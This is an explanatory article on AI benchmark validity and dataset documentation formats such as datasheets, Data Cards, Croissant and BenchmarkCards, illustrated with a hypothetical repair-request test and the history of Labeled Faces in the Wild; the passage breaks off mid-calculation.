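# Dataset Documentation and Benchmark Accountability: Using a Benchmark's History and Intended Use to Judge What Its Scores Show

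## Benchmarks, audits and the argument from a dataset's history

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a dataset of test items together with a rule for scoring a system's answers to them. Developers run new models on benchmarks and publish the scores, which customers, researchers and regulators take as evidence of what a model can do. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove cut in a surface as a reference point for measuring heights. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts that benchmarks entered computing in the 1960s, when buyers began comparing machines by their performance on standard tasks. AI research adopted the practice in the 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the work it funded on speech recognition and machine translation was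 making progress. Competing teams received the same problem and data, and a referee scored their systems.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks now have a role in the EU's AI Act, where they help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust and help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

Definitions of a benchmark differ in what they require. Raji and colleagues also require that a community of researchers has adopted the test as a shared way of comparing methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, also count a training set and a public leaderboard among a benchmark's parts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, requires only a dataset and a scoring metric. This shorter definition has the advantage of covering obscure tests too, which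 matters because a test that one firm builds and one customer believes can mislead that customer as badly as a famous one.

### From a score to a claim

A hypothetical city housing office wants software to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. A firm builds a test for such software from 200 messages that tenants sent to the office one January. Two of the office's clerks mark each message urgent or routine, and a system earns a point whenever its answer matches theirs. The clerks mark 20 messages urgent and 180 routine. One vendor's system scores 180 out of 200, and the vendor advertises it in a brochure as a product that "sorts repair requests with 90% accuracy".

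Getting from the score to the brochure takes more than one step. The first runs from these 200 messages to other messages like them. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalisation inference, and it is ordinary statistics. The score gives the error on the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

In this formula *f* is the system, *D<sub>e</sub>* the set of test items, *x<sub>i</sub>* a message and *y<sub>i</sub>* the clerks' mark. The function ℓ equals 0 when the system and the clerks agree and 1 when they do not, so the vendor's system has a test error of 0.1. The housing office cares about the expected error, *R(f)* = E[ℓ(*f(X)*, *Y*)], which is the average over all the messages that could come in. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the test error to estimate the expected error. The test items must be independent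 of the system, which rules out, for instance, items it was trained on. They must be independent draws from a single population of messages. And there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of all three conditions are sometimes sufficient. If the first two conditions hold, then with 200 items the system's true accuracy probably lies between about 85% and 94%.

The brochure invites the reader to go further, to the conclusion that the system can tell an urgent request from a routine one and that the office can therefore let it run the queue. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such a step as

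$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M(F)* stands for the measurements on a set of models, *A* for additional assumptions and *I* for the inference that somebody wants to draw. All the weight falls on *A*. For the repairs test, *A* has to include the assumption that July's messages resemble January's, when half the city's complaints concern heating. It has to include the assumption that the clerks' marks track danger and not, say, how angrily a tenant writes. That second worry concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that it is said to measure.

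The make-up of the test set matters as well. Only 20 of the 200 messages are urgent, so a program that marks every message routine would match the brochure's figure of 180 correct while missing every urgent one. Even if the vendor's system catches 16 of the 20 urgent messages, that is a small sample, and the system's true rate of catching urgent requests could lie anywhere from about 60% to over 90%.

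Such gaps also occur in practice. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) compares two reports on face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that the technology's failure rate had dropped to 0.2% by 2018. A 2019 report on the system used by London's Metropolitan Police found that 81% of the suspects it flagged were the wrong people. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. When hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watch list, a system that seldom errs on any one face can still raise mostly false alarms. A police force that read only the first figure would have had a poor idea of how the system would perform in use.

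### Provenance, lineage and contamination

Several of the assumptions in *A* concern the data's history: who wrote the messages, who marked them and what happened to them afterwards. A record of these facts is called the data's provenance. *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines provenance more generally as a record of the people, organisations, source material and processing steps that contributed to making a piece of data, shaping it or passing it on. The standard also provides for naming agents, meaning those who bear some responsibility for the data or for the activity that produced it. For the repairs test, a provenance record would name the housing office, the month, the two clerks, the instructions they worked from and the firm that assembled the result.

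Datasets can also derive from one another. If a second firm translates the 200 messages into Spanish and publishes them as a new test, the Spanish test is a derivative of the first. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) uses the word broadly, for datasets that contain the original material, datasets that add new labels to it, and models trained on it. But a work does not derive from everything involved in making it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a team that consults the repairs test while writing its own messages from scratch may have used the test without deriving anything from it, though it can be hard to tell use from derivation.

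A dataset's lineage is the whole chain of earlier datasets it came from and later ones made from it. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) represent lineage as a directed graph in which each node is a dataset and each arrow runs from a source to a dataset built with it. Starting from 83 datasets widely used in the later stages of training language models, they traced 430 datasets and 971 links between them.

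One reason to want the graph is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's items or answers. A contaminated model may simply remember the answers. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model regularly solved problems rated easy that were added to the site before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems added later.

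A training dataset can also be contaminated unintentionally, through the datasets it is built from. Li and colleagues found that a training dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the items in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark. The items came from upstream datasets that already contained them, not from Omni-Math directly. Similarly, if a training corpus included the Spanish derivative of the repairs test, a model could learn the answers to all 200 messages from a file in which the original is never named.

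### Auditing a system and auditing a benchmark

Investigating these matters is usually called auditing. Raji and Fried define an audit as any process that determines whether a technology is suitable for its intended use in the specified context of deployment. The definition leaves the method open, but an auditor can't assess the repair-sorting system in general under this definition. The audit has to determine whether the system is suitable for sorting this city's requests at this office, with its current clerks.

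*AI auditing* (2024) instead defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. The assessors must be separate from the team that engineered the system, but they can work for the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the companies that build the most capable models, calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information. It also distinguishes two activities that an audit may combine. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as the claim that the vendor's system scored 180. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, for example by trying the vendor's system on July's messages. Engineers who carefully test their own system against its intended use are carrying out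 an audit in Raji and Fried's sense, but not in either of the other two.

Raji and Fried's definition helps distinguish two jobs that "auditing with benchmarks" covers. An auditor of a *system* uses the 200 messages as part of the evidence on whether the software suits the housing office. An auditor of a *benchmark* treats the test as the technology in question. Its intended use is to measure how well software sorts repair requests, so the auditor reads the messages, questions the clerks and looks for copies of the items in training data. Without the second audit, a system may pass the first because of undetected flaws in the benchmark.

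OpenAI has published two examples of the second kind. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems from a curated set of 500 that many developers used to measure programming ability. At least six experienced software engineers independently examined each problem. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, most often automatic checks so narrow that they rejected working solutions. OpenAI had picked these problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the percentage does not apply to the rest of the set, but the roughly 82 flawed problems are at least 16% of the 500. OpenAI recommended switching to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026) describes a later audit of that test, which estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

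Audits of benchmarks can themselves go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argued that when an audit measures how scores change after small edits to test items, its verdict can result from software details that don't appear in the published numbers. They applied a six-point check to their own audit of five safety benchmarks and two models, and none of its results qualified as confirmatory.

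### The argument in four premises

An auditor who has only a benchmark's test items has to work out their history from scratch. Researchers have therefore repeatedly proposed that the people who know the history write it down. Raji and Fried ask for standard documentation of face datasets, and Eriksson and colleagues want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency as the models they test. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes the best-known format, the datasheet, which answers a standard set of questions about a dataset. The reasoning behind these proposals is roughly as follows.

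1. Whether a score supports a conclusion depends on the origin, contents and labels of the data.
2. A written record of the data's lineage and intended use lets someone other than the maker check whether the score supports the conclusion.
3. People can make such records accurate and usable at a bearable cost.
4. A failed check has consequences only if an identifiable party must answer for it.

Therefore, those who publish benchmark results or rely on them should keep such records and cite them.

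"Intended use" in the second premise means what the makers built the dataset for. The fourth premise connects to the conclusion because a record can name the maker, and a citation links whoever makes a claim to the record that should support it. Because the conclusion is a recommendation, the argument also assumes that catching unsupported claims is worth some effort, which few people would dispute. The numbered premises are more open to doubt, and the repairs test can show how each might be false.

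Suppose the housing office tries ten systems on its real mail for a month while clerks correct the mistakes, and the systems rank almost exactly as they did on the repairs test. The office could then reasonably use the test to choose among similar systems without knowing who marked the messages or when. In a milder case, a member of staff reads all 200 messages and their marks in an afternoon and finds them sensible. The office is then relying on the test's contents, but it still doesn't need to know where they came from.

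For the second premise, suppose that the firm writes a truthful record of the source, the month and the clerks. An outsider who reads it still cannot tell whether the vendor trained its system on the messages, because that is part of the model's history and the firm may never have known it. If privacy rules keep the messages closed, the outsider also has nothing to compare the record with. If the firm had instead written "two experienced clerks" when one temporary worker did all the marking, the outsider would be checking the vendor's claim against a false record.

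The third could fail for practical reasons. Perhaps the firm received the messages as an export from three merged mailboxes, nobody kept the script that had removed the duplicates, and one of the clerks has since retired. Reconstructing that history might take more work than collecting 200 new messages. *Datasheets for Datasets* concedes that datasheets create extra work for dataset makers, and that they cannot generally anticipate every use. A full and accurate record might also run to forty pages, which no one at a housing office will read.

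The fourth premise is about accountability, a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. Suppose a tenant reports a smell of gas, the system files the message as routine, and four days pass. The firm says it built the test for comparing prototypes, the vendor says it reported its score correctly, and the housing office says it relied on a published benchmark. If no one has to answer for the failure, discovering that the test was unsuitable may change nothing, which supports the premise. But the firm and the vendor can also face consequences without being held to account. Staff at a neighbouring office notice that every message in the test dates from January and tell colleagues elsewhere, and within a year no housing office buys software based on its score on that test. The vendor loses sales and the firm drops the product.

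## What a datasheet records

The datasheet takes its name from electronics. The maker of a capacitor publishes a sheet listing the part's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and engineers consult it before they build the part into a circuit. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a similar document. A January 2020 draft takes the comparison further than the final text. It notes that small differences between capacitors that seem insignificant in isolation can have serious consequences in a finished system, and that which differences matter depends on the system. Datasets are like components in this way because other people build them into products that the datasets' makers may never see.

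The comparison is weaker for testing. The draft notes that the International Electrotechnical Commission sets standards for how manufacturers make and test components, so a figure on a capacitor's datasheet can refer to a known procedure. A dataset's datasheet contains someone's prose answers to a list of questions. The draft therefore warns that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or demonstrate construct validity, though it may include enough information to show that construct validity is lacking. The final text omits this warning but adds no way to verify the answers. It is therefore easier to use a datasheet to cast doubt on a benchmark score than to confirm it.

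Gebru and colleagues have two main audiences in mind, the users of a dataset and its makers. Users need information to decide whether the dataset suits their task. Makers are supposed to benefit from writing the datasheet, so they should read most of the questions before they collect data, while they can still change their plans. If the firm behind the repairs test had read the question about the collection period in time, it might have asked the housing office for July's messages as well as January's.

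Gebru and colleagues took roughly two years to refine the questions. They posted a first draft in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. They tested the questions by writing datasheets for two widely used datasets, one of faces and one of movie reviews, and then gave the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies. In response to how the teams behaved, Gebru and colleagues reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no and added a section on uses. They also dissolved a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", because teams tended to avoid such questions when they were grouped together and were more likely to answer them at the relevant stage of the work.

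Lawyers prompted another change. The list no longer includes questions about whether a dataset complies with regulations. Its questions instead cover facts, such as whether the people in the dataset knew about the collection and consented to it. An auditor can also do more with a description of what happened than with the maker's own judgment that it was legal.

### The seven groups of questions

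The final list of questions runs from why a dataset was made to how it is maintained. A reader judging a benchmark needs some of the answers far more than others.

Under *motivation*, the makers state why they created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it. If the firm writes that it built the repairs test to compare prototypes, the housing office learns that the firm didn't design it to show that a product is ready for live use. A reader can tell from the funder's name whether someone with a stake in the scores paid for the test, but not whether the funder influenced anything. A reader who suspects influence has to look at the items.

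The makers answer questions on *composition*, including whether the items are a sample from a larger set and, if so, how they verified that the sample is representative. The answer affects whether the test error is a good estimate of the expected error. The office could estimate a system's accuracy over a year from a random sample of that year's messages, but not from messages that all came from January. The makers also report known errors. Suppose the firm reports that the clerks marked 6 of the 200 messages wrongly. A system that is right about every message would then score 97%, and a system that scores 99% must have reproduced at least four of the clerks' mistakes, possibly because it had seen the answers.

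The composition section also records whether the dataset relies on outside material, such as web pages or other datasets. If a benchmark consists of links, the linked pages can change or disappear, so two vendors who download it a year apart may end up with different tests. If it reuses another dataset, the reader also needs that dataset's record.

Under *collection*, the makers describe how they acquired and sampled the items, who did the work and for what pay, and over what period. They should also say whether the content dates from the same period, since a recent crawl of the web can include old news articles. This matters for a benchmark because text that was public for years before it was collected may already be in a model's training data, even if the makers keep the finished test private.

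The questions on *preprocessing, cleaning and labelling* cover what the makers did to the data, whether they kept the raw version and whether their software is available. An auditor with the raw data and the software can repeat the work and see what it removed. The 2020 draft has an example in its datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs for testing face recognition. The dataset's makers kept only faces that an automatic detector had found, and the detector seldom found faces turned to the side. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a system can recognise faces in profile.

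None of the questions is directly about who assigned the labels. One is about who took part in the collection, and another calls for a description of any labelling, so the firm could answer both truthfully without mentioning that two clerks from the same office did all the labelling. The labels are a benchmark's answer key, so readers have good reason to want to know who assigned them.

The *uses* section lists tasks that people have already used the dataset for and tasks it should not be used for. The list of unsuitable tasks is the most direct way to rule out a conclusion drawn from a score. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild rules out high-stakes tasks, such as law enforcement, so a police force could not cite a good score on the dataset to support a purchase without contradicting the datasheet. A task missing from the list is not necessarily suitable, because it may be one that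 nobody thought of.

The *distribution* section of a datasheet gives the licence, any restrictions and the release date. The licence affects whether an outside auditor can obtain a copy. The release date helps readers check for contamination, because a model whose training data ends before that date cannot have learned from the published test file, although it may have learned from the source texts. The most useful entry under *maintenance* is the erratum, the list of corrections. Readers can use it to identify which scores came from a faulty version and so aren't comparable with later ones.

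### A datasheet for movie reviews

*Datasheets for Datasets* includes a complete example in its appendix, for a dataset that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee built at Cornell University. They built it to support research on sentiment polarity, which means deciding whether a text is positive or negative about its subject. Five bodies funded the work, including the US National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation. The dataset contains movie reviews from an internet newsgroup, an early kind of discussion forum. The early versions have 1,400 reviews, and version 2.0 has 2,000. The datasheet dates version 2.0 to 2014, which is probably wrong, since the paper it cites for the dataset appeared in 2004.

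The labels came from the reviewers' star ratings. Software searched each review for a rating, converted it to "positive" or "negative", and deleted it from the text. On a five-star scale, four or more stars counted as positive and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, the thresholds were three or more and one or fewer. Pang and Lee discarded reviews with ratings in between.

A system with 90% accuracy on the dataset can tell strong praise from strong criticism, but the score is not evidence of how it handles lukewarm reviews, which the dataset excludes by design. The cutoffs on the two rating scales also don't quite match. A review of two stars out of five (40%) counts as negative, while a harsher review of one and a half stars out of four (37.5%) is discarded as lukewarm.

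The software also missed some half stars, and the datasheet notes that this affects the negative labels. Missing a half star can only lower a rating, so a middling review of two and a half out of five becomes a two and is labeled negative, but the error cannot make a middling review positive. Some reviews in early versions also gave the rating in several places, and the software did not delete every mention. A system could have used the remaining mentions to find the label, so a score on this dataset means little without a version number.

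The datasheet contradicts itself on sampling. One answer says the dataset was intended to be a random sample of newsgroup reviews, apart from a limit of 40 per author. A later answer gives the same limit but calls the sample otherwise "arbitrary". In the 2020 draft, the first answer reads "(presumably) intended to be a random sample", which may explain the discrepancy. Unless someone confirmed the intent in the meantime, removing "presumably" turned a guess into a statement. According to both versions, no one tested whether the sample was representative, so an auditor should not treat it as random.

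Six answers read "Unknown to the authors of the datasheet". They concern the following matters:

- whether the data includes anything confidential
- the procedures used for collection
- who did the collecting and what they earned
- the period of collection
- any ethics review
- export controls and similar restrictions

Gebru and colleagues had not made the dataset, and they wrote "unknown" where they could not find an answer in the available documentation. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from an "unknown" about ethics review that Cornell held none, but anyone who claims that it held one needs further evidence. The same entry would mean more if Pang and Lee had written the datasheet, because then the information would probably be lost.

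How much a gap matters depends on the claim at issue. A gap about export controls has no bearing on what a score shows. The missing collection period matters to someone who wants to know how a system would handle reviews written today, but other answers narrow it down. Pang and Lee first released the dataset in 2002, so the reviews in that release were written by then. The collectors' missing names matter less than they would for the repairs test, since the labels came from the reviewers. An auditor could also ask Pang and Lee, whose contact details are in the datasheet. An explicit "unknown" is more useful than a blank, which a reader could take to mean "no", "not applicable" or "nobody looked".

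### Other formats for describing data

Some other documentation formats cover details that a datasheet leaves out. In 2018 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data. According to the 2020 draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, Bender and Friedman suggest recording the native language or socioeconomic status of the people who label the data. For the repairs test, this could show whether the clerks were likely to understand a tenant who plays down a gas leak in dialect. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding such questions to a datasheet where they fit.

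*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) is styled after the "Nutrition Facts" panel on American food. The person making the label chooses from a set of modules, and software uses the data to generate some of them, such as charts that plot pairs of variables against each other. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) replaced these statistics with written context, after feedback that context was important. An outside team, the Data Nutrition Project, builds the labels, so the dataset's maker does not have to write them. But the team needs access to the data, which is an obstacle with proprietary datasets and would also be one with benchmarks that have secret test items.

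*Data Cards* (2022) proposes structured summaries that include what is unknown about a dataset and facts that nobody could learn by examining the data, such as the firm's reason for choosing January. Each team can adapt the template to fit its existing work, but two cards may then have different headings, which makes the datasets harder to compare.

All these documents consist largely of prose, which software cannot easily process. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a file format. A Croissant file has four layers: general facts such as the dataset's name and version, a description of its files, the structure of its records, and the records' role in machine learning, such as which are for testing and which field holds the label. A program can load a dataset from this description without custom code.

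MLCommons (2026), the consortium that maintains the Croissant format, counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata by February 2026. This count shows little about how many have the kind of documentation Gebru and colleagues want, because MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires fields such as a name, description, licence, creator and publication date, but no statement of purpose, funding or labelling. Large hosting sites generate the core fields automatically.

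Croissant's newest version tracks provenance in a form that software can follow, which datasheets were never meant to do. In one of the specification's examples, the entry for ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately corrupted pictures, links to ImageNet, the collection it derives from, and names the corruption step. Dataset makers can also attach to each label a record of the person who assigned it.

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that covers more of what a datasheet records. It adds 20 fields for matters such as limitations, recommended uses, the number of labels per item and the annotators' demographics. The paper's entry for DICES-350, a dataset of ratings of how safe chatbot conversations are, reports that the makers recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for low-quality work, which left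 57 women and 47 men. This detail lets a reader ask whether the 19 removed raters were careless or merely disagreed with the rest. However, 19 of the 20 fields hold free text, so although software can find the entry on limitations, a person still has to judge whether it is any good.

### What a benchmark needs besides

Suppose two firms build benchmarks from the same 200 repair requests, which clerks have labelled urgent or routine. One firm scores a system on the share of all requests it labels as the clerks did, and the other on the share of urgent requests it catches. A program that labels everything routine scores 90% on the first benchmark and zero on the second. A single datasheet could still describe the data in both, because it records the items and labels, while the benchmarks differ in their scoring rules.

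In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmarks need a separate format. They count the metrics and the processing steps before and after a test as parts of the benchmark, and they argue that dataset formats do not address them. Their template has fields for the benchmark's goal, the tasks it assesses and the interpretations that would misrepresent it. It also covers the metrics, the exact calculation, how to read high and low scores, the results of well-known systems for comparison, and the makers' checks on the benchmark's quality. For benchmarks that test for harms, the card also lists the risks.

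The template's example card for BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a language model's answers rely on social stereotypes, shows why the calculation matters. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". The card defines accuracy as the percentage of correct answers, and the bias score as the percentage of answers other than "unknown" that fit a stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" to 90 out of 100 such questions, and 8 of its other 10 answers fit the stereotype, its accuracy is 90% and its bias score is 80%. Without the definition, a reader might think that 80 of the 100 answers were biased, when only 8 were.

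Even so, an auditor could not recompute the published results from the card. It lists two bias scores, one for questions with enough information and one for questions without, but gives only one calculation. The entry for out-of-scope uses, "Deploying models without addressing biases", is weaker still, because it is advice about models and does not identify any conclusion that a BBQ score cannot support.

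The card for RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how readily a model produces offensive text, is more helpful on this point. It lists as a limitation that the benchmark relies on another program, Perspective API, to score the model's output, so a reader can see that a bad score might partly reflect that program's errors. Sokol and colleagues add that a social media company trying to filter offensive output should choose this benchmark, while a researcher studying fairness in question answering should choose BBQ.

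A BenchmarkCard does not replace a datasheet. Its template has a field for the data's source but none for the benchmark's makers, funder, version, release date or errata, although a linked paper may supply some of these. A reader with only the card could learn how to interpret a score but not who paid for the benchmark or whether anyone has corrected it since its release.

| Format | What it adds to a datasheet | What it leaves out |
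|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Background of the labellers, such as their native language | Anything other than language data |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | Statistics computed from the data (first version); a description by outsiders (second version) | Some of the datasheet's detail; the second version also drops the statistics |
| Data Card | A shorter summary that teams can adapt | Some of the datasheet's detail; uniform headings |
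| Croissant | Files, test splits and source datasets in a form that software can read | Purpose, funding and labelling, in its required core fields |
| BenchmarkCard | The ability measured, the scoring rule and how to read a score | Makers, funder, version and errata |

Dataset documentation has begun to include information that describes a test as well as its data. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that datasets submitted to this track of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, must include fields from Croissant's extension. Submissions that leave them out may be rejected. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS asks authors to state which real-world concept the data should measure, give evidence that it does so, and list the uses for which they have established validity and those for which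 they haven't. The call for papers also asks what claims a contribution supports and under what assumptions. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's notation, these are *A*, the assumptions that lead from a measurement to a conclusion.

A card is also more useful next to the score it explains. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that attaches one to every reported result, so that someone looking up a model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, finds a description of GPQA in the same place.

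### Uses, changes and time

Gebru and colleagues also concede that dataset makers may be unable to detect some biases even in uses they foresee. For example, to find out whether the repairs test treats older tenants' messages differently, the firm would need to know the tenants' ages, and privacy rules might prevent the housing office from disclosing them.

Datasets also change. Gebru and colleagues recommend an updated datasheet with each new version of a dataset that changes rarely. For streaming data, the 2020 draft suggests that makers might record the number of items per second instead of a total. But someone checking a benchmark score needs to know which items the system was given on a certain day. Makers can use Croissant to record a checksum for each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. An auditor can then compare checksums to confirm that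 a vendor ran its system on the file the documentation describes. For a dataset that keeps growing, MLCommons recommends recording checksums only for complete files.

The extra work for makers is harder to avoid. Gebru and colleagues expect datasheets to save some effort in answering individual enquiries, but they think organisations will still have to change their workflows and incentives to make time for writing them. The 2020 draft also mentions legal risks, including the accidental release of proprietary information. The final text omits this, though company lawyers would probably still raise it.

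Software could reduce the work. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that generates a Croissant file from a dataset, but the tool includes the responsible-AI fields only if a person supplies them. Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, use language models to compile benchmark cards from papers and hosting sites. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, because makers who use software to answer the questions do not stop to reflect on them. This objection is strong for a dataset that someone is still planning but much weaker for a twenty-year-old benchmark, since reflection cannot change how its makers collected the data. For an old benchmark, the problem is that software can only compile what somebody wrote down. If it had worked from the same sources as the datasheet for the movie reviews, it should have left the same six answers unknown.

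## Intended use: who sets it and what happens when use changes

A datasheet has separate places for a dataset's purpose, its licence and the tasks it doesn't suit. People call all three its "intended use", but they are settled in different ways. The makers choose the purpose when they decide what to build. Whoever holds the rights to the data decides what others may do with it. The conclusions the data supports depend on what it contains and how the test works, not on anyone's decision.

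### Purpose, permission and evidence

DukeMTMC's licence permitted more than the dataset was built for. Researchers at Duke University built it from video they recorded on campus, to test systems that follow several people across several cameras, and released it in 2016. Other researchers then used it heavily for person re-identification, which means recognising someone from one camera's footage in another's. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan) reports that the makers had not intended the dataset for face recognition research, but that its licence let anyone adapt it for non-commercial work. The re-identification researchers therefore needed no further permission. It is less clear how far they departed from the dataset's purpose, since the makers had named surveillance among the applications they had in mind.

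The repairs test can show how permission to use a benchmark differs from evidence that its scores are meaningful. Suppose the firm licenses its 200 messages for academic research only, and the housing office's month-long trial shows that the test ranks systems much as real mail does. A vendor that uses the test to choose between two of its own prototypes breaks the licence but has good evidence for its choice. More often, a use is permitted but lacks such evidence. Even a licence that allows every use is not evidence that a score on the data means much.

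A benchmark's scores can also fail to support the use its makers intended. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the collection of news photographs, for comparing face recognition methods. Biometric Update's *Sighthound boasts LFW benchmark results for its facial recognition system* reports that by late 2015 Google had scored 99.63% on it and the Chinese search company Baidu 99.77%. The test has 6,000 items, so the two scores differed by about eight items, and at least five answers in the key were wrong. LFW could no longer compare the best systems well, even though comparing methods was still its purpose.

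### Labeled Faces in the Wild from 2007 to 2019

LFW began as an unplanned use of another dataset. Tamara Berg, David Forsyth and colleagues at Berkeley had worked with captioned pictures from Yahoo News. *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) gives the number of pictures as half a million. The group's software used the captions to work out who was in each picture, and was right 77% of the time. Other researchers soon asked to train and test their own programs on these faces. Because the collection contained so many wrong names and duplicates, each team made its own cleaned-up subset. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues explain in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a 2007 technical report, that this demand persuaded them to prepare the data thoroughly. They named the faces by hand, removed duplicates and wrote rules for using the new dataset.

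In their report's "Intended Uses" section, Huang and colleagues describe a task now usually called face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The system must not have seen either person during training. The researchers wanted pictures not taken for face recognition research, since earlier collections mostly came from controlled settings. They acknowledged that news photographs have biases of their own, with few faces that are badly lit or seen from the side.

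LFW's makers thus recorded its purpose from the start, and more carefully than many do. But they described a task without saying what conclusions a score could support. Peng and colleagues observe that the makers gave no intended use beyond the study of face recognition. The makers even made the optimistic claim that a method that worked on LFW would probably also work well in a complete system that used the same software to find the faces.

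In its early years, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) was too hard for anyone to base a product on it. The best reported accuracy in 2010 was 84.5%, on the version of the task that allowed the most training data, and random guessing would have scored 50%. The best result has since reached 99.9%, which is about as high as a score can usefully go. According to the LFW home page, the answer key wrongly marks seven pairs as the same person, so a system that was right about every pair would score 99.88%.

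In *Labeled Faces in the Wild: A Survey*, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to training on large outside collections of faces. They also report that human volunteers scored 99.2% on the test, and still scored 94.3% when researchers hid the faces and left only parts of the hair, body and background. Many of the pictures show celebrities, whom the volunteers may have recognised. Even so, the test does not measure face recognition alone, because people can get most answers right without seeing a face, and a system could learn to use the same clues.

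The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild revised their instructions as researchers' use of the benchmark changed. *Labeled Faces in the Wild: Updates and New Reporting Procedures* (Huang and Learned-Miller, 2014) described two "unforeseen uses". Some researchers were training on outside data, and others were testing methods that had learned from no labelled pairs. The 2007 rules covered neither practice, so scores from very different methods had ended up side by side. Huang and Learned-Miller replaced the two original sets of rules with six and sorted the published results accordingly.

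They did not address the arrival of companies, which had already begun. Three commercial systems, from VisionLabs, Aurora and Face++, joined the LFW results page between January and March 2014. Peng and colleagues used archived copies of the site to estimate when each result had appeared. Only 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Vendors have a strong incentive to post a score of 99%, but part of the shift came from academics leaving. Non-commercial results fell from 35 to 8, perhaps because an almost solved problem offers researchers little to publish.

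In 2019, twelve years after the release, LFW's makers added a disclaimer to its home page saying that nobody should use it to conclude that an algorithm is "suitable for any commercial purpose". They explained that success at comparing two photographs is weak evidence of success at searching for one face among many. LFW has very few children, no babies, hardly anyone over 80 and relatively few women, and some ethnic groups are missing. It is also too small to support firm conclusions about subgroups. The same team had presented the variety of the photographs as a strength in 2007, when the alternative was mostly pictures taken in laboratories. The photographs had not changed by 2019, but other researchers had shown by then that face recognition systems worked less well for some demographic groups than for others.

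The disclaimer did not end the practice. In 2021, Peng and colleagues identified four commercial systems whose sellers were advertising their LFW scores. SAFR, a vendor of face recognition software, makes a similar claim on an undated support page, where it reports an accuracy of 99.687% on LFW and calls its figures "indicative of real-world algorithm performance".

A score reported for a benchmark can come from a substantially different test, as SAFR's page shows. The page reports that the software finds 96.66% of true matches, so it misses about one in 30. LFW's standard test has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so SAFR's error rates would give an accuracy of about 98.3% on it. SAFR's higher reported figure requires about ten non-matching pairs for every matching one, which is the ratio the page describes. SAFR also reports using more than 10,000 people, while LFW contains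 5,749, so some of them must have come from elsewhere. And it corrected the benchmark's known errors before testing, which LFW's makers ask users not to do because earlier entrants were tested without those corrections.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a police force wants to search for a suspect's face among a million driving-licence photographs, and a vendor offers a system that made no mistakes on LFW. False matches, in which the system takes two different people for the same person, matter most here. Half of LFW's 6,000 test pairs show different people, so the system was tested for false matches on 3,000 pairs.

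If the system's true false-match rate is *p*, the probability that it makes no false match on *n* independent pairs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so lucky a result would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

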